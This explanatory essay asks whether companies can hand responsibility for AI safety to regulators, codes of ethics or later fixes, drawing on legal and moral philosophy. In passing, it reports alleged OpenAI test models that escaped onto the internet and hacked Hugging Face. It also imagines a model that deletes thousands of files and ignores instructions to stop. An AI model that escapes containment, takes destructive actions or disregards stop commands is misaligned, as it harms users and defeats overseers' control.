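# Whether responsibility for AI safety can be handed over to regulators, codes of ethics or future technical fixes

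## What responsibility means and what could be handed over

Responsibility for AI safety covers the duties that people and organisations have to keep artificial intelligence (AI) systems from doing harm, and what they owe when harm happens anyway. The companies that build AI systems share these duties with the businesses that use them, the people who operate them and governments, but there is no settled view of who owes what. The question of whether responsibility can be handed over often comes up when a company releases a model, harm follows, and the company replies that it obeyed the law, followed its code of ethics and was working on a fix. All of that may be true, but it is not obvious how much of the company's responsibility, if any, passes to the law, the code or the fix.

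A recent dispute partly fits this pattern. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, over an attack the previous July, when experimental OpenAI models reached the public internet and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the state alleges OpenAI knowingly tested the technology without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and that its attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the attack one of 80 known incidents. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that it had since published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. The company added that the suit appeared to single it out over a challenge every major AI lab had identified,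 and said it would help advance safety standards for the whole industry.

### Hart's sea captain

Part of the difficulty is that "responsible" has several senses. In the 1960s the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished four and illustrated them with a short story about a drunken sea captain. Karin Boxer quotes the story in her chapter of Pulman's *Hart on Responsibility*.

The captain was responsible for the safety of his passengers and crew. Hart called this *role-responsibility*, the duties that come with a place or office. He used "role" loosely enough to include two friends on a mountaineering trip who agree that one will look after the food and the other the maps. The captain then got drunk every night and was responsible for the loss of the ship, which is *causal responsibility*. Things can be causally responsible too, and the captain insisted that the winter storms were.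 Some people thought him insane, but the doctors considered him responsible for his actions. They meant that he had *capacity-responsibility*, the ability to understand what law and morality require, to deliberate and to act on what he decided. The courts found him responsible for his negligence and for the loss of life and property, and Hart added that he was morally responsible for the deaths. These are cases of *liability-responsibility*, meaning that the captain met the conditions for punishment, payment or blame.

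The distinction between forward-looking and backward-looking responsibility cuts across Hart's list. *Forward-looking responsibility* is a duty to see to it that something happens or does not happen, while *backward-looking responsibility* concerns blame, answers or payment for what has already happened. *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a woman who sees someone drowning. Beforehand, she ought to jump in and try to rescue them; afterwards, others may praise her for trying or blame her for refusing. The distinction matters for handing over responsibility because someone can take on the forward-looking kind without the backward-looking kind. A relief captain who takes the bridge at midnight becomes responsible for the ship's safety from then on, but nobody would blame her for the rock it struck at eleven. Similarly,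 a company can sincerely say that safety is its responsibility while denying that it is responsible for a particular accident.

### A collision at sea

In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) adapt Hart's senses of responsibility to AI and apply them to an imaginary accident, this time involving a ship with no captain on board. They divide liability into legal and moral liability, and leave out capacity because they assume the people involved have it. They also insist on the full sentence "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O", so that anyone who uses the word "responsible" has to say who is responsible, in which sense, and for what.

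A crewless cargo ship is sailing between two ports under the control of an operator on shore. The operator sees that it is heading for a crewed vessel, but the connection drops before the operator can change its course or speed, and the ship switches to autonomous operation. Its machine-learning collision-avoidance system depends on cameras and laser sensors. With heavy rain and salt on the camera lenses, the system fails to detect the other vessel. The crew of that vessel expect the ship to follow the international rules for preventing collisions. They cannot communicate with it and have too little time to get out of its way, and several of them die.

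Porter and colleagues count something as a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. Many things pass this test, including the lost connection, the missing command from the operator, the dirty cameras and the software failure. Their model also counts the actors behind these conditions as causes, namely the communications provider, the operator, the ship's owner, the technology companies and the maritime regulators. Having so many causes raises the problem of many hands, which is the difficulty of finding anyone responsible when many people each contributed a part. But being a cause only makes an actor a candidate for blame or liability.

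Roles narrow the question somewhat. The operator had a legal duty to follow the collision rules, and the owner, the maintenance team and the system's developers had tasks and duties of their own. Porter and colleagues think it is fair to give someone a duty only if it is clear, fits the situation, is feasible and does not conflict with that person's other duties. Their example of an unfeasible duty is taking safe control of a self-driving vehicle in under ten seconds. The collision-avoidance system had a task but no duties. They reject talk of transferring moral duties to the machine because it is not a legal person and, in their view and that of most philosophers who have written on the point, not a moral agent.

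Liability in negligence depends on whether somebody owed the dead sailors a duty of care, broke it, and so caused their deaths. Relevant questions include whether the owner had the cameras inspected, whether the manufacturer allowed for salt water, and whether the installer explained how to maintain them. Some liability doesn't require the prosecution to prove carelessness. Under British regulations of 1996, the owner can commit an offence if the ship broke the collision rules, unless the owner shows that it took all reasonable precautions.

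For moral responsibility, Porter and colleagues require that the actor caused the outcome, acted voluntarily and could reasonably have foreseen the consequences, which is close to the list that *Computing and Moral Responsibility* finds in most philosophical accounts. The operator does not meet the second requirement, because sending no command was not a choice when the link was down. Unless the operator could have done something else, such as raising an alarm, the blame belongs elsewhere. So the operator was a cause of the deaths and had a duty to prevent them, but is probably not to blame. People could foresee and control the hazard of dirty sensors, and Porter and colleagues ask whether those in charge of maintenance were careless or were under pressure to save time and money.

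The example is simple because anyone who sends a camera to sea can expect salt. When an AI system causes harm that nobody could have foreseen or controlled, some philosophers see a responsibility gap, meaning that nobody can fairly be held responsible for the harm.

People usually divide responsibility for AI among three parties, and the ship example includes all of them. A *developer* builds the system, as the technology companies did. A *deployer* puts it to work or offers it to others, as the owner did. A *user* operates it, as the operator on shore did. One company can be all three at once. OpenAI, for example, built the models that attacked Hugging Face and was running them in its own tests.

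### Answering to someone

Accountability, unlike any of Hart's senses of responsibility, requires someone to actually ask for an account. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which is whoever receives the account, such as a court, a parliament, an auditor or even a journalist. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

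Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, had European public bodies in mind, but his definition is not limited to them. He includes the possibility of consequences because without it an actor is only supplying information. Bad publicity can be enough, and the forum does not have to impose the consequences itself. An ombudsman, for example, can expose a failure and leave it to parliament to act. Bovens does not count transparency alone as accountability, because an organisation can publish a great deal without any particular body examining it.

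In its dispute with California, OpenAI points to the reports it has published and says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office. According to Smalley, the state alleges that the company answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. Bovens allows an actor to impose the obligation on itself, as in a voluntary audit, so the independent report might partly meet it. But the amount OpenAI published doesn't show whether it let a forum question the company.

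### What could pass to someone else

With these distinctions in hand, "handing over responsibility" turns out to cover at least four different transactions.

The simplest thing to hand over is a *task*, and daily life depends on people doing so. When an electrician agrees to rewire a homeowner's kitchen, the wiring becomes the electrician's job. Hart's mountaineers did the same with the food and the maps. The homeowner still has a residual duty, such as choosing somebody competent, and how large that duty is remains to be argued.

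The *cost of harm* can be handed over about as easily. *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility* (Gardner, 2008) gives the example of Gardner's insurer, who must pay for storm damage to his house because of a contract, although no one did anything wrong. Gardner observes that people can also take on the consequences of someone else's wrong, by promise or contract or by holding a position such as employer or parent. A software supplier could likewise agree to cover its customers' losses. But some consequences cannot be transferred, such as a driving ban, which an insurer cannot serve for a customer.

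*Authority to decide* differs from a task. The electrician does what the homeowner asked for, but two neighbours who let a surveyor fix their boundary have agreed to accept an answer they may not like. A company that wants the government to decide how safe an AI model must be is offering to hand over this kind of authority. Authority can pass only as far as the recipient takes it up, and it tends to bring new obligations. In Bovens's example, a parliament delegates authority to a minister and then calls the minister to account for its use.

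*Answerability*, which means owing others an explanation of what one did and why, is hard to hand over. Suppose a driver glances at a phone and hits a parked car. An insurer can pay and a solicitor can write the letters, but if the car's owner asks why the driver was looking at the phone, the reasons are still the driver's. Gardner calls the ability to explain oneself, by offering a justification or excuse, "basic responsibility". He says that it extends only to one's own actions, and that no contract or statute can confer it or take it away.

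However, Gardner distinguishes the ability to explain oneself from the duty to explain oneself to a particular person. He counts the duty among the consequences that moral and legal rules attach to wrongdoing, and he accepts that such consequences can fall on someone who did not do the wrong, such as a government minister. When a minister explains to parliament what an official did, parliament does get an answer, but Gardner's distinction does not settle whether that answer replaces the official's own or only adds to it. Some philosophers argue that a person can choose to take on answerability for harm that an AI system caused, even after the event.

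Writers also disagree about whom a responsible party must answer to. Antony Duff, quoted in Gardner's *Relations of Responsibility*, holds that being responsible always means being answerable to some person or body with the standing to demand an account. If so, a company could admit that it must answer but maintain that it owes answers only to the regulator, not the public.

Answerability can also weaken without anyone trying to hand it over. Loi and Spielkamp (2021), in *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations*, describe an employee in a public personnel office who ranks candidates with rating software. She has little training and little time, her managers push the tool, and she uses it for a kind of post it does not suit. She still has a duty to explain her rankings but can no longer do it well. Asked for her reasons, she can truthfully say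 that the software looked like the best way to be fair and accurate. Loi and Spielkamp think no reasonable person should accept this as an adequate answer, and the rejected candidate may have no right to one from the employee's boss.

### Regulators, codes and later fixes

In its reply at the start of this section, the company named three places where responsibility might go. One is the *regulator*, the public bodies that make and enforce the rules. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that OpenAI asked the state to strengthen its AI safety law after the Hugging Face attack. According to Pho (2026) in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, the existing law had not covered the attack, so the regulator could have taken over little of the responsibility in that case.

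Another is a *code of ethics*, which here includes a company's published safety commitments. A company can have a code without following it. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that, according to the watchdog group the Midas Project, OpenAI committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control over its models, and then did not do so. The last is a *later technical fix*, an engineering change, not yet made, that would remove the danger.

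Under Porter and colleagues' scheme, an institution such as a regulator can hold duties and answer for them. A code of ethics is a text, and a future fix does not yet exist, so neither can take on anyone's duty. A company that points to its code must therefore mean that following the code was all it owed. If it points to a coming fix, it must mean that it was entitled to go ahead without one. Both are claims about how much the company owed in the first place, and even if they are true, they do not transfer any duty to anyone else.

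## The argument that delegating a task leaves a duty behind

A company that hires an auditor or answers to a regulator has brought in another party with duties of its own. It doesn't follow that the company now has fewer. The argument that it keeps a duty has three premises:

1. Whoever creates or controls a serious risk to others owes them reasonable care.
2. Giving the work of care to someone else changes how the first party meets that duty, not whether it has one.
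3. Regulators, codes of ethics and future repairs cannot meet the duty in full, because regulators know less than the company, codes are general, and future repairs do not yet exist.

So the party that creates the risk keeps a duty.

Premise 1 is hard to reject for familiar risks. A builder who digs a trench across a pavement ought to put a fence round it, though he need not guarantee that nobody will fall in. With AI, people argue mostly about how serious the risks are and how much care is reasonable.

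Premise 2 leads to a useful conclusion only when combined with premise 3. If a woman owes a friend £50 and her sister pays him on her behalf, the debt was hers all along, but she has nothing left to do. According to premise 3, no one else fully discharges a company's duty in this way. That is partly a factual claim, and it may be truer of some regulators than of others, since an inspector who works inside a plant every day knows far more about it than one who reads its annual report.

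The argument supports only the *weak thesis*, that delegating a task always leaves a residual duty to choose the other party well, check on its work and step in if it fails. People sometimes use the same premises to argue for the *strong thesis*, that nothing can be transferred, so a company owes exactly as much after delegating as before. The example of the electrician and the kitchen already counts against the strong thesis, since a homeowner who hires an electrician doesn't have to learn wiring.

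### Seeing to it that the dog gets fed

The political philosopher Robert Goodin (1995), in *Responsibilities*, offers a reason to accept premise 2. He gives duties and responsibilities the same form, "A ought to see to it that X". In a duty, X is something that A does, while in what he calls a task-responsibility, X is a result, such as the dog having eaten. A can bring this about by filling the bowl, asking a neighbour to do it or letting the dog find food in somebody's dustbin.

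But Goodin thinks that seeing to it that the dog is fed requires A, at a minimum, to be satisfied that some process will get the dog fed, to check now and then that it is still working, and to change or replace it if it isn't. Someone who never checks is irresponsible even if the dog happens to eat. Goodin calls this supervisory responsibility when the result depends on what other people do. *Moral Responsibilities and Duties*, a blog essay on his account, gives the example of a ship's captain who lets the first officer steer but must still see to it that the officer keeps clear of icebergs.

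A critic could reply that Goodin has built the leftover duty into the words "see to it". Somebody whose only duty is to file a form by Friday has no duty left once it is filed. Reasonable care lies between these two kinds of duty. It doesn't guarantee a result, but no fixed list of actions covers all it requires, and a company that has done everything on its list may still notice that people are getting hurt.

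*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) includes in its definition of delegation the transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability from one party to another, which seems to contradict premise 2. However, one party can take on responsibility while the other keeps it, as with the electrician and the homeowner.

Legal writing on AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) tends to treat delegation in this second way. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) says people should take care in choosing an agent and the tasks they give it, and calls a failure to do so negligent selection. If the agent then picks other agents for parts of the job, the person who started it is more likely to face a claim of negligent supervision.

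*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) considers a person whose agents handle dozens of items an hour. The paper argues that she should be judged by whether she inspected and corrected the agents' work as much as the risks required, rather than by whether she foresaw the particular message that did harm, since she deliberately gave up control of each message. By this standard, she may not need to read every message, but she would have to check more carefully if the agents were handling medical records than if they were booking rooms.

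### Non-delegable duties and a swimming lesson

English tort law, the law of civil wrongs, has recognised duties that survive delegation since the nineteenth century. Normally, someone who hires an independent contractor does not have to pay for harm caused by the contractor's carelessness. The exceptions are *non-delegable duties*, which the defendant still owes after handing over the work. In an 1883 case, a man was having his house rebuilt when the builder cut carelessly into the wall shared with the neighbour, and both houses partly collapsed. Lord Blackburn said that the owner could hire a builder, and could make the builder promise to cover any loss, but remained liable to the neighbour.

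The UK Supreme Court's *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013) set out when such duties arise. In July 2000 a ten-year-old girl went with her class to a public pool in Basildon for a swimming lesson in school hours. A swimming teacher took her group, with a lifeguard present. The girl got into difficulties and suffered a serious brain injury from lack of oxygen. The council ran the school but employed neither the teacher nor the lifeguard. It had bought the lessons from Beryl Stopford, who traded as Direct Swimming Services.

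Because Stopford was an independent contractor, the council was not liable in the way an employer would be. The question was whether the council itself owed the girl only reasonable care in what its own staff did, or had to make sure that whoever gave the lesson took care. A High Court judge rejected the second possibility before trial, and the Court of Appeal agreed by two to one.

Lord Sumption, with the agreement of the other four Supreme Court judges, said that apart from cases about highways and hazards, non-delegable duties have five features:

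1. The injured person is a patient or a child, or is especially vulnerable or dependent on the defendant for some other reason.
2. An earlier relationship puts that person in the defendant's care and implies that the defendant has taken on a positive duty to protect them.
3. The person has no control over whether the defendant does the work itself or uses someone else.
4. The defendant has given a third party a function that is an integral part of that duty, along with the control over the person that goes with it.
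5. The third party was careless in that very function, not in some side matter.

The swimming lesson fitted all five. Swimming was part of the school's teaching, and the council had handed both the teaching and the supervision to Stopford. The court therefore restored the girl's claim and sent the case back for a judge to find the facts, since nobody had yet proved that the teacher or the lifeguard was careless. If either was, the council had broken its own duty, however well it had chosen them. Lady Hale added that a school does not meet its responsibility just by choosing people who seem competent.

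Lady Hale also imagined three girls hurt in carelessly run swimming lessons. One goes to an expensive private school, one to a state school with its own swimming staff, and one to a state school that uses a contractor. The first can sue under her parents' contract, and the second can sue her teacher's employer. Lady Hale thought ordinary people would be baffled if the third could not sue her school.

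The legal scholar Glanville Williams objected in 1956 that only the party at fault should pay, and that contractors were often richer than those who hired them. Lady Hale answered that large organisations now outsource their responsibilities to much poorer contractors with little or no insurance. Her point about who can afford to pay is a good reason for a rule of liability but a weaker one for a moral claim about who owed what duty.

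*Woodland* gives premise 2 less support than it seems to. Lord Sumption called non-delegable duties exceptional. A council that only has to arrange transport, for example, is not liable for a careless taxi driver if it chose the firm with care. An AI company could say that it undertook to supply software, not to look after the public, and most people an AI system might harm are not in the company's custody. The older cases about dangerous work look closer to premise 1, but Lord Sumption thought many of them rested on arbitrary distinctions. He also denied that the degree of risk alone could make a duty non-delegable.

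However, the weak thesis requires less than *Woodland*, where the council could be liable without having been careless itself. It requires only that a party take care in choosing whom to delegate to, checking their work and stepping in when needed. Even in the taxi case, the UK Supreme Court left the council liable for its own negligence in selecting a contractor. So a duty to choose carefully remains even where the law lets a party meet its original duty by hiring someone.

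### Handovers that seem complete

Some transfers seem to leave no duty behind. At the end of her shift, a hospital doctor hands her patients to a colleague and goes home. If one of them gets worse overnight, nobody thinks she should have been watching. The duty has passed to her colleague because he is qualified, has agreed to take the patients, knows what he needs to know about them and has the power to act, and because she has given up control of the ward. She is still responsible for the treatment she gave before she left and for anything she forgot to tell him.

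*Nursing Assistant in Italy* holds that a professional who delegates care to a nursing assistant always keeps some supervision, because the assistant has little freedom to make decisions. The assistant must promptly report anything unusual. A person who delegates a task keeps more of the duty when the recipient has less room for independent judgement.

A handover can also fail when there is a qualified doctor on duty. In *When doctors pass the buck*, the physician Tracey Delaplain (2015) describes her sister's last hours in hospital, when a nurse withheld the morphine that the daytime doctor had ordered. When Delaplain protested, the doctor who came said, "I'm just the night doc." In her account, the night doctor held the post without accepting the duty of care that came with it. The daytime doctor had left the order but was not there to enforce it. If anyone besides the night staff still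 had a duty during those hours, it was the hospital.

Selling a car separates the seller from the risk even more completely. A private seller who honestly describes the brakes does not have to check on the buyer's driving. If she knew that the brakes were failing and kept quiet, she should ring the buyer at once. But after an honest sale she may have no duty left, which counts against the word "always" in the weak thesis. A narrower thesis is easier to defend, in which some duty remains for as long as the party continues to create or control the risk.

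A company that runs an AI model on its own servers keeps running it after a regulator approves the model. The company can change the model or switch it off at any time, and the regulator usually cannot. Approval therefore gives the regulator little control over the model.

### The division of moral labour

The best case against premise 2 starts from the fact that nobody can look after everything. Societies set up courts, inspectorates and professions so that each person can do a limited job and trust others to do theirs. Philosophers call this the *division of moral labour*. *The division of moral labour and the basic structure restriction* describes it as assigning the pursuit of some values to institutions rather than individuals, and relates it to John Rawls's view that principles of justice apply only to a society's basic institutions. Under this division, a citizen who pays her taxes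 can attend to her children without having to work out what she owes the poor.

Roles limit duties in a similar way. A defence lawyer doesn't have to decide whether her client is guilty, because a court will. On this view, an AI company should build a good product and tell the regulator the truth, and the regulator should decide how much risk the public will bear. A company that replaced the regulator's judgement with its own would be making a decision nobody elected it to make.

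Constant checking also defeats the purpose of delegating, because a company director who reopens every decision an expert makes has in effect stopped using the expert. *Where is the Care in Caremark* (2025), on directors' legal duties, quotes the economist Kenneth Arrow's remark that responsibility must be "intermittent" if authority is to keep its value.

Critics accept most of this but question how far it goes. Murphy (1998), in *Institutions and the Demands of Justice*, agrees that institutions usefully reduce the burden on individuals, but denies that separate basic principles apply to each. In a symposium with Munoz-Dardé, Samuel Scheffler defends the division between institutions and individuals because it accommodates different values, and says it does not excuse economic self-interest. Murphy and Scheffler were writing about social justice, so their views apply to product safety only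 by analogy. Goodin assigns special tasks to particular people when that does more good, and adds that if the arrangement fails, everyone shares the blame for having set it up.

### The executioner of Paris

Charles-Henri Sanson is a famous test case for the claim that a role can excuse what a person does in it. According to The Paris Review, he became executioner of Paris in 1778, served Louis XVI and then the republic, and operated the guillotine throughout the 1790s. He executed the king, among others. By the end of his life many French people regarded him as a hero.

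In *Professional Detachment*, Arthur Applbaum (1995) uses the executioner Sanson to test the arguments that lawyers and other professionals give for doing things in their jobs that would otherwise be wrong. Sanson could say, much as lawyers do, that judging was the court's business, that he carried out lawful sentences without favour and that his office was necessary. If these arguments do not excuse what Sanson did during the Terror, they are not enough to excuse lawyers either. Lawyers need to show that their role deserves to exist and to be filled in that way.

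*Moral Responsibilities and Duties* cites the philosopher R. S. Downie's view that a person who accepts a role is responsible for it as if he had created it, and that he can always resign or refuse an order. *Excuses, excuses* (2025) draws on Applbaum to argue that AI developers cannot justifiably leave moral questions to others. It finds from existing studies that developers think they are responsible for more than their role but lack a professional community to which they could submit their choices.

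A defender of roles can reasonably reply that Sanson killed people with his own hands for courts that were sending innocent people to their deaths, while the defence lawyer works in a system whose prosecutor, judge and right of appeal justify her one-sidedness. An executioner who spared whoever he thought innocent would also have made himself the sole judge of guilt. Perhaps an AI engineer under a competent regulator is more like the lawyer.

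But on this reply, the excuse holds only if the rest of the system works. A lawyer who finds out that the judge has taken a bribe cannot go on as before. Anyone who relies on their role as an excuse therefore has to pay some attention to the institutions around them and act when those institutions plainly fail. The defender can say that this duty is light, and in a well-run system it is, but some duty remains after the task is delegated.

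### Heroic responsibility

The other extreme comes from *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who also writes about the dangers of AI. *Heroic Responsibility*, an entry on the online forum LessWrong, quotes the passage. Hermione thinks that the responsible way to deal with bullying is to tell a teacher. Harry answers that she is still responsible after telling the teacher, and that neither the school rules nor trying one's best is an excuse: "you've got to get the job done no matter what." This view extends the strong thesis by also removing the limits of reasonable care.

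The idea appeals because some good things happen only when somebody does more than their job requires. In a LessWrong discussion also called *Heroic Responsibility*, one commenter gives the example of E. D. Morel, who worked for a shipping company in the 1890s. Morel noticed that its ships took guns and manacles to the Congo and came back with rubber. It wasn't his job to find out why, but he did, and went on to campaign against the abuses there.

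However, heroic responsibility demands too much as a general duty. Another commenter points out that the world contains countless problems that nobody is going to solve, and that it would be absurd to make them all one person's job. Someone else found the idea "immensely toxic" in a friendship with a person who threatened suicide and blamed them for not helping enough. Defenders reply that people choose which problems to take on, and that a manager might take heroic responsibility for her business but not for the whole world. That makes the idea much easier to live with, but it also means the idea can't prove that a company has a duty, since the company could choose not to take on the problem.

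Doing everything oneself can also keep others from doing their part. In a talk at Stockholm University, Goodin argued that people have a general duty to let others do their duty. *Safe-by-Design* raises a similar objection to designers who try to remove every uncertainty from a product. It praises them for protecting people, but says they deny users and others any responsibility for safety and lose the benefit of what users know.

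### Signing off a release

Suppose a company builds an AI model that can work with files on customers' computers. An outside auditor tests it for three weeks and passes it. The company's safety lead signs the release form, and a month later the model deletes thousands of files.

If the auditor missed a subtle flaw that any competent tester would probably have missed, the lead still owes people an explanation of why she relied on the audit. But she has a good one, and it would be unfair to blame her. Under the strong thesis, she would have had to test everything again herself, which would have left little point in hiring the auditor.

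Now suppose the auditor tested an older version of the model, from before the company let it delete anything, and the version number was on the first page of the report. Or suppose an engineer had told the lead a week earlier that the model sometimes ignored an instruction to stop, and she never passed this on. In either case, the clean audit does little to excuse the lead.

Deans at UC Santa Barbara who have to sign a letter on financial matters are in a similar position. Drawing on private-sector case law, the university's guidance suggests that signatories need only check what is easy to verify and investigate what they actually know about. The safety lead fails the first part if she overlooks the version number and the second if she ignores the engineer. The guidance also recommends doing what several deans did, which was to go through the letter with the staff running the accounting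 systems and ask about any problems. Anyone approving a release that could injure people should do at least as much.

Her duty also depends on her authority. If her managers let her sign the form but would have overruled a refusal, they gave her a task without the authority to do it properly, and the duty to stop the release stayed with them. The auditor has duties as well, and the company might recover some of its losses if the auditor was careless. But the company, like the owner of the house in 1883, would still have to answer to the people who were harmed.

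If the auditor had tested the final version, with full access, for every danger the company knew about, the lead would have had little to do except read the report and ask a few questions. Premise 3 is that no regulator, code or future repair can cover that much, and whether this is true depends on what each can do.

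## Whether responsibility disappears when many people contribute

One person may sign the release form for a model that dozens or even hundreds of developers helped build, and few of them ever see the whole. If the model deletes customers' files, each developer can truthfully say that their own part was small. The political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980), writing about government officials, named this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*.

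### Blaming the top or blaming everyone

People often respond by blaming whoever is in charge. According to Wikisum's *Thompson*, a set of student notes on the article, Thompson objects that leaders have only imperfect control over the people below them and that real organisations are not tidy chains of command. Politicians also seem very willing to "accept full responsibility", because doing so cuts the inquiry short. In *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, Thompson (2014) calls this a familiar ritual. The leader typically suffers few consequences, and people often stop looking for anyone else who was responsible.

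In the Dutch child benefit scandal, an algorithm rated single mothers and people with foreign-sounding names as more likely to commit fraud. The consequences at the top were more serious in this case, as the scandal brought down the government. Yet Tricia Griffin, who studies the ethics of AI developers, says in Maastricht University's *AI's moral architects* that nobody considered including the developers in the discussion.

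Others blame the organisation as a whole, or everyone in it equally. Thompson objects that this treats the people who protested the same as those who went along. He does not object to fining organisations, and thinks a court can do so whether or not an organisation counts as a moral agent. But individual members still suffer the consequences and individual officials have to carry out any reforms, so he also wants to know what each of them did.

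Under Thompson's test, a person is morally responsible for an outcome if something they did or failed to do was a cause of it, and they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. Porter and colleagues apply a similar test to the crewless ship. In *Designing Responsibility*, Thompson (2017) argues that the test works better in large organisations than people suppose, provided investigators describe the harm precisely. They may have no hope of establishing who caused the environmental damage from the 2010 Gulf of Mexico oil spill, but they can more easily find out who failed to take the usual safety precautions when drilling the well. Similarly, an investigator could ask who let the AI model delete files before anyone had checked that it would stop when told to.

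### The excuses officials give

People in organisations are often replaceable, so they can say, "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." Suppose an engineer ships an update she knows is broken, and a colleague would have shipped it an hour later if she had refused. Her refusal would have saved nobody. But if that excuses her, it also excuses the colleague and anyone else who might have taken the job, and nobody is responsible for an update that somebody chose to ship. Thompson therefore counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary for the outcome had no other act been sufficient to produce it. The engineer's act meets this test because, without the colleague, the update would have gone out only if she shipped it.

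According to Wikisum's notes, the excuse has some force when the harm is slight, or when the person also claims that someone else would have done worse. Their example is Gerstein, a Nazi officer who stayed in his post to keep a worse man out of it. Whether this justifies staying depends largely on how much harm the person actually prevents.

"It's not my job" is a good excuse for people whose jobs are far removed from the decision. An adviser who recommended a policy did not make the final choice, but the more influence she had over it, the less the excuse reduces her blame.

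Thompson accepts ignorance as an excuse only if it was neither deliberate nor negligent. Not knowing which employee would skip which check does not excuse an executive who should have known that such mistakes were likely, for example because she had given her staff strong incentives to finish quickly.

Officials who say "I had no choice" rarely mean it literally. They usually mean that they disliked all their options, like the captain in Aristotle who must throw his cargo overboard or lose the ship. Thompson asks which alternatives they realistically had. Government regulators may have had to let oil companies drill in deep water, but they could have insisted that the companies spend more on safety.

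Thompson rejects most of these excuses, but he still thinks that in a disaster like the oil spill, the harm can exceed what all the individuals together could reasonably be blamed for. He may be right, but the same mismatch can occur when only one person is involved. A driver who glances at a phone can kill a whole family, and people still regard the driver as responsible for the deaths.

In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (2009), Braham and van Hees respond to the 1980 article by arguing that philosophers are too quick to declare a shortfall in individual responsibility "in principle". When many people contribute, it is certainly harder to find out who did what, but it doesn't follow that no individual is responsible.

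### Nissenbaum's four barriers

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem to computers. She warned that accountability was weakening because of four barriers: many hands, "bugs" that people treat as inevitable, the computer as scapegoat, and ownership without liability. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), which she wrote with Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, looks for each of the four in machine learning.

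*Many hands* contribute to every stage of making a model. One team decides what the model should predict and gathers the data. Others choose the type of model, train many versions and pick the one that scores best, and another team monitors how it behaves in use. A bias in the original data can grow when a different team later chooses between versions. Many developers also start from a general-purpose model trained by a large company, such as the language model BERT, which is itself the work of many people. If the finished system treats some group unfairly, the fault may lie with the firm that adapted the model or with its original maker, which may never have said clearly what the model was suitable for.

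Still, Cooper and colleagues see tracing such harms as a technical challenge that people can meet. They suggest auditing every stage of development rather than only the finished product. If they are right, developers are partly responsible for the difficulty, since they could keep the records an auditor would need.

The excuse that bugs are inevitable is more plausible in machine learning than it was for older software, because even a well-made statistical model makes some mistakes. Cooper and colleagues imagine a system for detecting skin cancer that its developers expect to be right 94 per cent of the time. The developers can say the system is working as promised if it makes mistakes at the expected rate, and call the shortfall a bug if it does much worse. Either way, nobody answers to a patient whose tumour was missed. But somebody decided that 94 per cent was good enough, and can explain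 why. Views of what is inevitable also change as tools improve, so it may now be careless to miss a fault that nobody could have found ten years ago.

Nissenbaum compared using the *computer as scapegoat* to blaming a shooting on the bullet, which was a cause of the death but had no intentions. Developers of machine learning can also blame chance, because a model trained on the same data in a different order may be better or worse at detecting tumours. They can blame mathematics too. When people said that Northpointe's risk-assessment tool for criminal justice was racially biased, the company replied that different measures of fairness were incompatible and pointed to one by which the tool showed no bias. Even if the mathematics was correct, somebody had to choose which measure to satisfy.

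*Ownership without liability* is a different sort of barrier, because everybody may know who owns the system. The owner claims the profits and the trade secrets but disclaims liability for any harm in the terms of service. According to Cooper and colleagues, some companies refuse independent audits by citing trade secrecy, and some blame the user, as in accidents involving Tesla's Autopilot.

These barriers can weaken when a profession changes its expectations. Cooper and colleagues point out that many computer scientists came to expect developers to look for unfair discrimination and correct it, when they could have dismissed it as a bug or as a built-in feature of AI.

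### What developers think they answer for

For *Dislocated accountabilities in the "AI supply chain"* (2023), David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers in companies, universities and open-source projects. The engineers often felt that questions in responsible AI guidelines fell outside their power, abilities or role. One reason was *modularity*, the practice of building software from separate parts so that people can work on one without knowing the details of the rest. An engineer could then see possible harms as the responsibility of the previous or next person in the chain.

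Modularity makes large systems manageable, and some of the ignorance it produces is genuine. Someone who publishes code for recognising faces may never learn whether a customer has put it in a doorbell or a weapon. But she knows what the code does, and she can say how well it works and what it should not be used for. If everyone in the chain assumes that the next person will check, the checking may never happen, even if they all do their jobs competently.

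For *The ethical wisdom of AI developers* (Griffin, Green and Welie, 2024), Griffin interviewed 40 developers from around the world in 2022, recruiting them through LinkedIn and promising them anonymity. Twenty-seven had been unsure at some point in the previous five years about the right thing to do with a model or dataset. When she asked where they had gone or would go for help, 15 named colleagues or teammates, 11 named their managers and nine said there was nowhere to go. One would have asked the people affected by the system, and nobody mentioned consulting a code of ethics. A robotics developer said that during development "nobody is going to ask you how ethical issues were considered", although people who complained later would want to know.

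In the same interviews, seventeen developers said they could pause a project or pull part of it from use while somebody looked into a possible harm. Thirteen could only take the matter to a manager, and seven said they had no such authority. The developers also made choices that had moral consequences, though they often thought of them as technical decisions. One had to decide how much fairness to give up for safety, and settled on a compromise.

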